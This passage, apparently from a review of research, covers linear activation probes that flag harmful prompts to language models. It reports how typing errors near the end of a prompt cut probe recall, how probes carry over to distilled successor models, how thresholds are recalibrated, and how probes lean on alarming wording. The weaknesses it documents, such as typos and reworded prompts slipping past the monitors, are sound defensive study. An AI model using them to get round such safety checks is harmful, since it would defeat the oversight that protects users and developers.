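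The effect faded quickly. About ten tokens further on, less than 15% of it remained. If a vector of length R turns by an angle θ, its tip moves by

2R sin(θ/2)

which is 0.77R for 45° and only 0.09R for 5°. The probe's score changes only to the extent that this movement lies along its weight vector w. A probe that reads just the last token is therefore most exposed to mistakes near the end of a prompt.

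The researchers then added about three small errors to each of 168,440 prompts from their 29 datasets. The errors were mistyped letters, misplaced capitals and changed punctuation, mostly near the end of the prompt. At a 1% false positive rate, the recall of a linear probe on the last token fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although its AUROC only fell from 0.998 to 0.993. Most verdicts did not change, and the median malicious prompt's score stayed almost the same, but one in twenty malicious prompts had its score fall by about 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A new threshold could not restore the lost recall, because 85.4% is already the recall with a threshold chosen on mistyped text.

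David and colleagues compared several remedies. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each probe lost. In the second test, every other word contained a typing error, which is far more errors than ordinary users make.

| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| The same, with typing errors in its training data | 3.7 | – |
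| The same, reading after a fixed added text | 0.6 | – |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Reading more tokens solved most of the problem for errors near the end of the prompt. A larger classifier on the last token alone did not help. When errors were spread throughout the prompt, the plain mean over all tokens did worst, since it cannot give the damaged tokens less weight.

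For the third row, the system adds about 30 fixed tokens after the prompt, and the probe reads the activations at the end of them, where the effect of the errors has faded. The system discards these tokens before the model answers. The process took less than 4 milliseconds for a single prompt and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

The added text helped less on unseen datasets. It raised average recall on clean prompts from 38.9% to 47.2%, but typing errors then lowered recall by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 without the added text. These averages are hard to interpret because a probe that already misses most attacks has less recall to lose. Still, they suggest that a developer should choose better training data before addressing typing errors.

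### Carrying a probe to a new version of the model

Companies often replace their language models, and the image studies showed that fine-tuning changes a network's features, so a probe trained on the old model might stop working on the new one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger model R1.

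The training data were the 450 prompts of XSTest, which include harmless questions that sound alarming and harmful counterparts that use the same words. A second test used OR-Bench, which includes both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one differed by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successor. Yet the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out XSTest prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

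A small example shows how a probe can keep working after the direction between harmful and harmless prompts changes. Suppose a layer has two activations and the probe uses only the first, so its weights are w = (1, 0). In the base model, the average harmful prompt differs from the average harmless one by (4, 0). In the successor, the difference is (4, 2.3), which points 30° away from the old direction. The gap between the average scores is still 4, so the probe ranks prompts as well as before if the scores vary no more than they did. A new probe that used both activations could have a gap of 4.6.

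The angle poorly predicted how well the probe would work. In the four distilled models, the safety direction had turned by 30° or more, but the probes' scores on XSTest changed by at most 0.011. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one that separates prompts starting with "How" from the rest, turned about as much in these models. A developer should therefore test the old probe on the new model rather than rely on the angle.

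Retraining still helped a little. A new probe trained on the successor with the same XSTest prompts had an AUROC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old one. Retraining takes little work if the developer has kept the labelled prompts, since only the activations have to be computed again. The evidence covers base models from two families, Qwen and Llama, and one distillation recipe. A successor trained from scratch would have different features, so there would be no reason to expect the old probe's weights to fit it.

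### Resetting the threshold

AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not change if every score rises or falls by the same amount. A deployed classifier compares each score with a fixed threshold, so such a shift can make it miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At the same thresholds, the probes caught 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because toxic prompts there got lower scores.

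Changing the model can also shift the scores. At the default threshold, a 50% estimated probability of harm, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. With the same threshold, these probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

The remedy is to recalibrate the probe's threshold. The developer runs the probe on harmless texts from the new source or model and picks the threshold that gives the intended false positive rate. This requires no harmful examples, but checking the result requires a second set of harmless texts.

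Recalibration fully solves the problem only if harmful and harmless scores have shifted together. If they have moved closer to each other, the developer can restore the false positive rate but not the recall. The linear probe caught 38.9% of malicious prompts on unseen datasets even with a new threshold chosen for each dataset.

### Does a probe read meaning or words?

A probe trained to detect harm may rely on alarming words instead. If so, it should wrongly flag harmless text that contains them, whereas a probe that recognises harm should still work when the wording changes. Researchers test for this by comparing the probe with a classifier that receives only the text, for instance as counts of words or short letter sequences.

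Tsatsos found that probes outperformed text-only classifiers on XSTest, where both classes contain alarming words. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.73, while the probes on the four base models had 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier fell to 0.64 and the probes to between 0.67 and 0.84, with the Llama probe only 0.03 better than the text-only classifier. These results suggest that the probes use more information than the words alone, but the size of their advantage depends on the test.

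The probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so apparent danger triggered the additional false alarms. The probes were trained on XSTest, which consists largely of hard harmless examples and their harmful counterparts. Training on one such collection therefore did not prevent false alarms on another.

Wang and colleagues argue that probes mostly learn surface patterns. On random splits, classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well as their probes, mostly reaching more than 95% accuracy. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

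This is strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, but weaker evidence that they had to. Their harmless training data came from ordinary instruction sets, so phrasing was a useful clue, and nothing in training discouraged the probes from using it. The results also don't include harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way, which the probes might have classified as harmless too. When the researchers asked the language models whether prompts were harmful, the models classified at least 96% correctly. The models could therefore tell harmful prompts from harmless ones on these datasets, even though the probes had learned a cruder distinction.

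A harder test uses pairs of prompts that share a topic and a similar form, where only one prompt asks for something harmful. For example, one might ask about spreading malicious software and the other about analysing it after an attack. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used 450 such pairs, which language models generated and Schwarz checked by hand.

Schwarz fitted a probe to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of five language models, using the difference between the class averages. The AUROC was at least 0.996 on an ordinary test, but 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scored higher in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a threshold set to catch 95% of the AdvBench prompts also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless prompts in the pairs.

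Recalibration did not fix this. With thresholds chosen on other pairs, the two error rates still averaged 23% to 33%. Logistic regression and small neural networks trained on the same 200 prompts flagged at most 21% of the harmless prompts but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. XSTest, the usual test for false alarms, did not reveal the problem, since the simple probes flagged at most 1.2% of its harmless prompts.

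Text-only classifiers trained on the same 200 prompts did even worse on the pairs, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, so the activations carried some information beyond word counts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found a similar result on a different task, predicting which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, a probe on Llama was fully correct 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-based classifiers. The probe had scored 94% on ordinary requests, so misleading wording greatly reduced its accuracy too.

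### Training on harmless lookalikes

The tested remedy for this weakness is to train on hard harmless examples. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some matched pairs from the main set and tested them on others from that set, the AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Classifiers trained on the main set reached 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction, which counts against Wang and colleagues' view that learning surface patterns is inherent to probing.

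However, the classifier may have relied on wording rather than meaning. Text-only classifiers trained on the matched pairs also reached about 0.95 on the main set, and adding the activations did not measurably improve them. The harmful and harmless prompts must therefore still have differed in wording, perhaps because requests for analysis use different verbs from requests for help with an attack. Language models also generated all the sets of pairs from similar instructions, so the good results on new pairs may not extend to requests that people write.

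A developer without matched pairs can get part of the benefit from broader data. Schwarz also fitted probes to about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and set their thresholds on another 1,074. On the main set of pairs, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful prompts and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other sets, they flagged only 5% to 14% of the harmless prompts but caught 56% to 91% of the harmful ones. These probes read and weighted the activations differently, so the improvement isn't due to the data alone.

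Harmless examples alone were not enough to stop false alarms on scientific text when classifying whole exchanges. The probes that He and colleagues trained to look for several suspicious windows still did worse in professional conversations full of technical terms, especially long ones with many turns. A company whose users include biologists or security engineers should therefore measure the false positive rate on their conversations separately, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate for these users.
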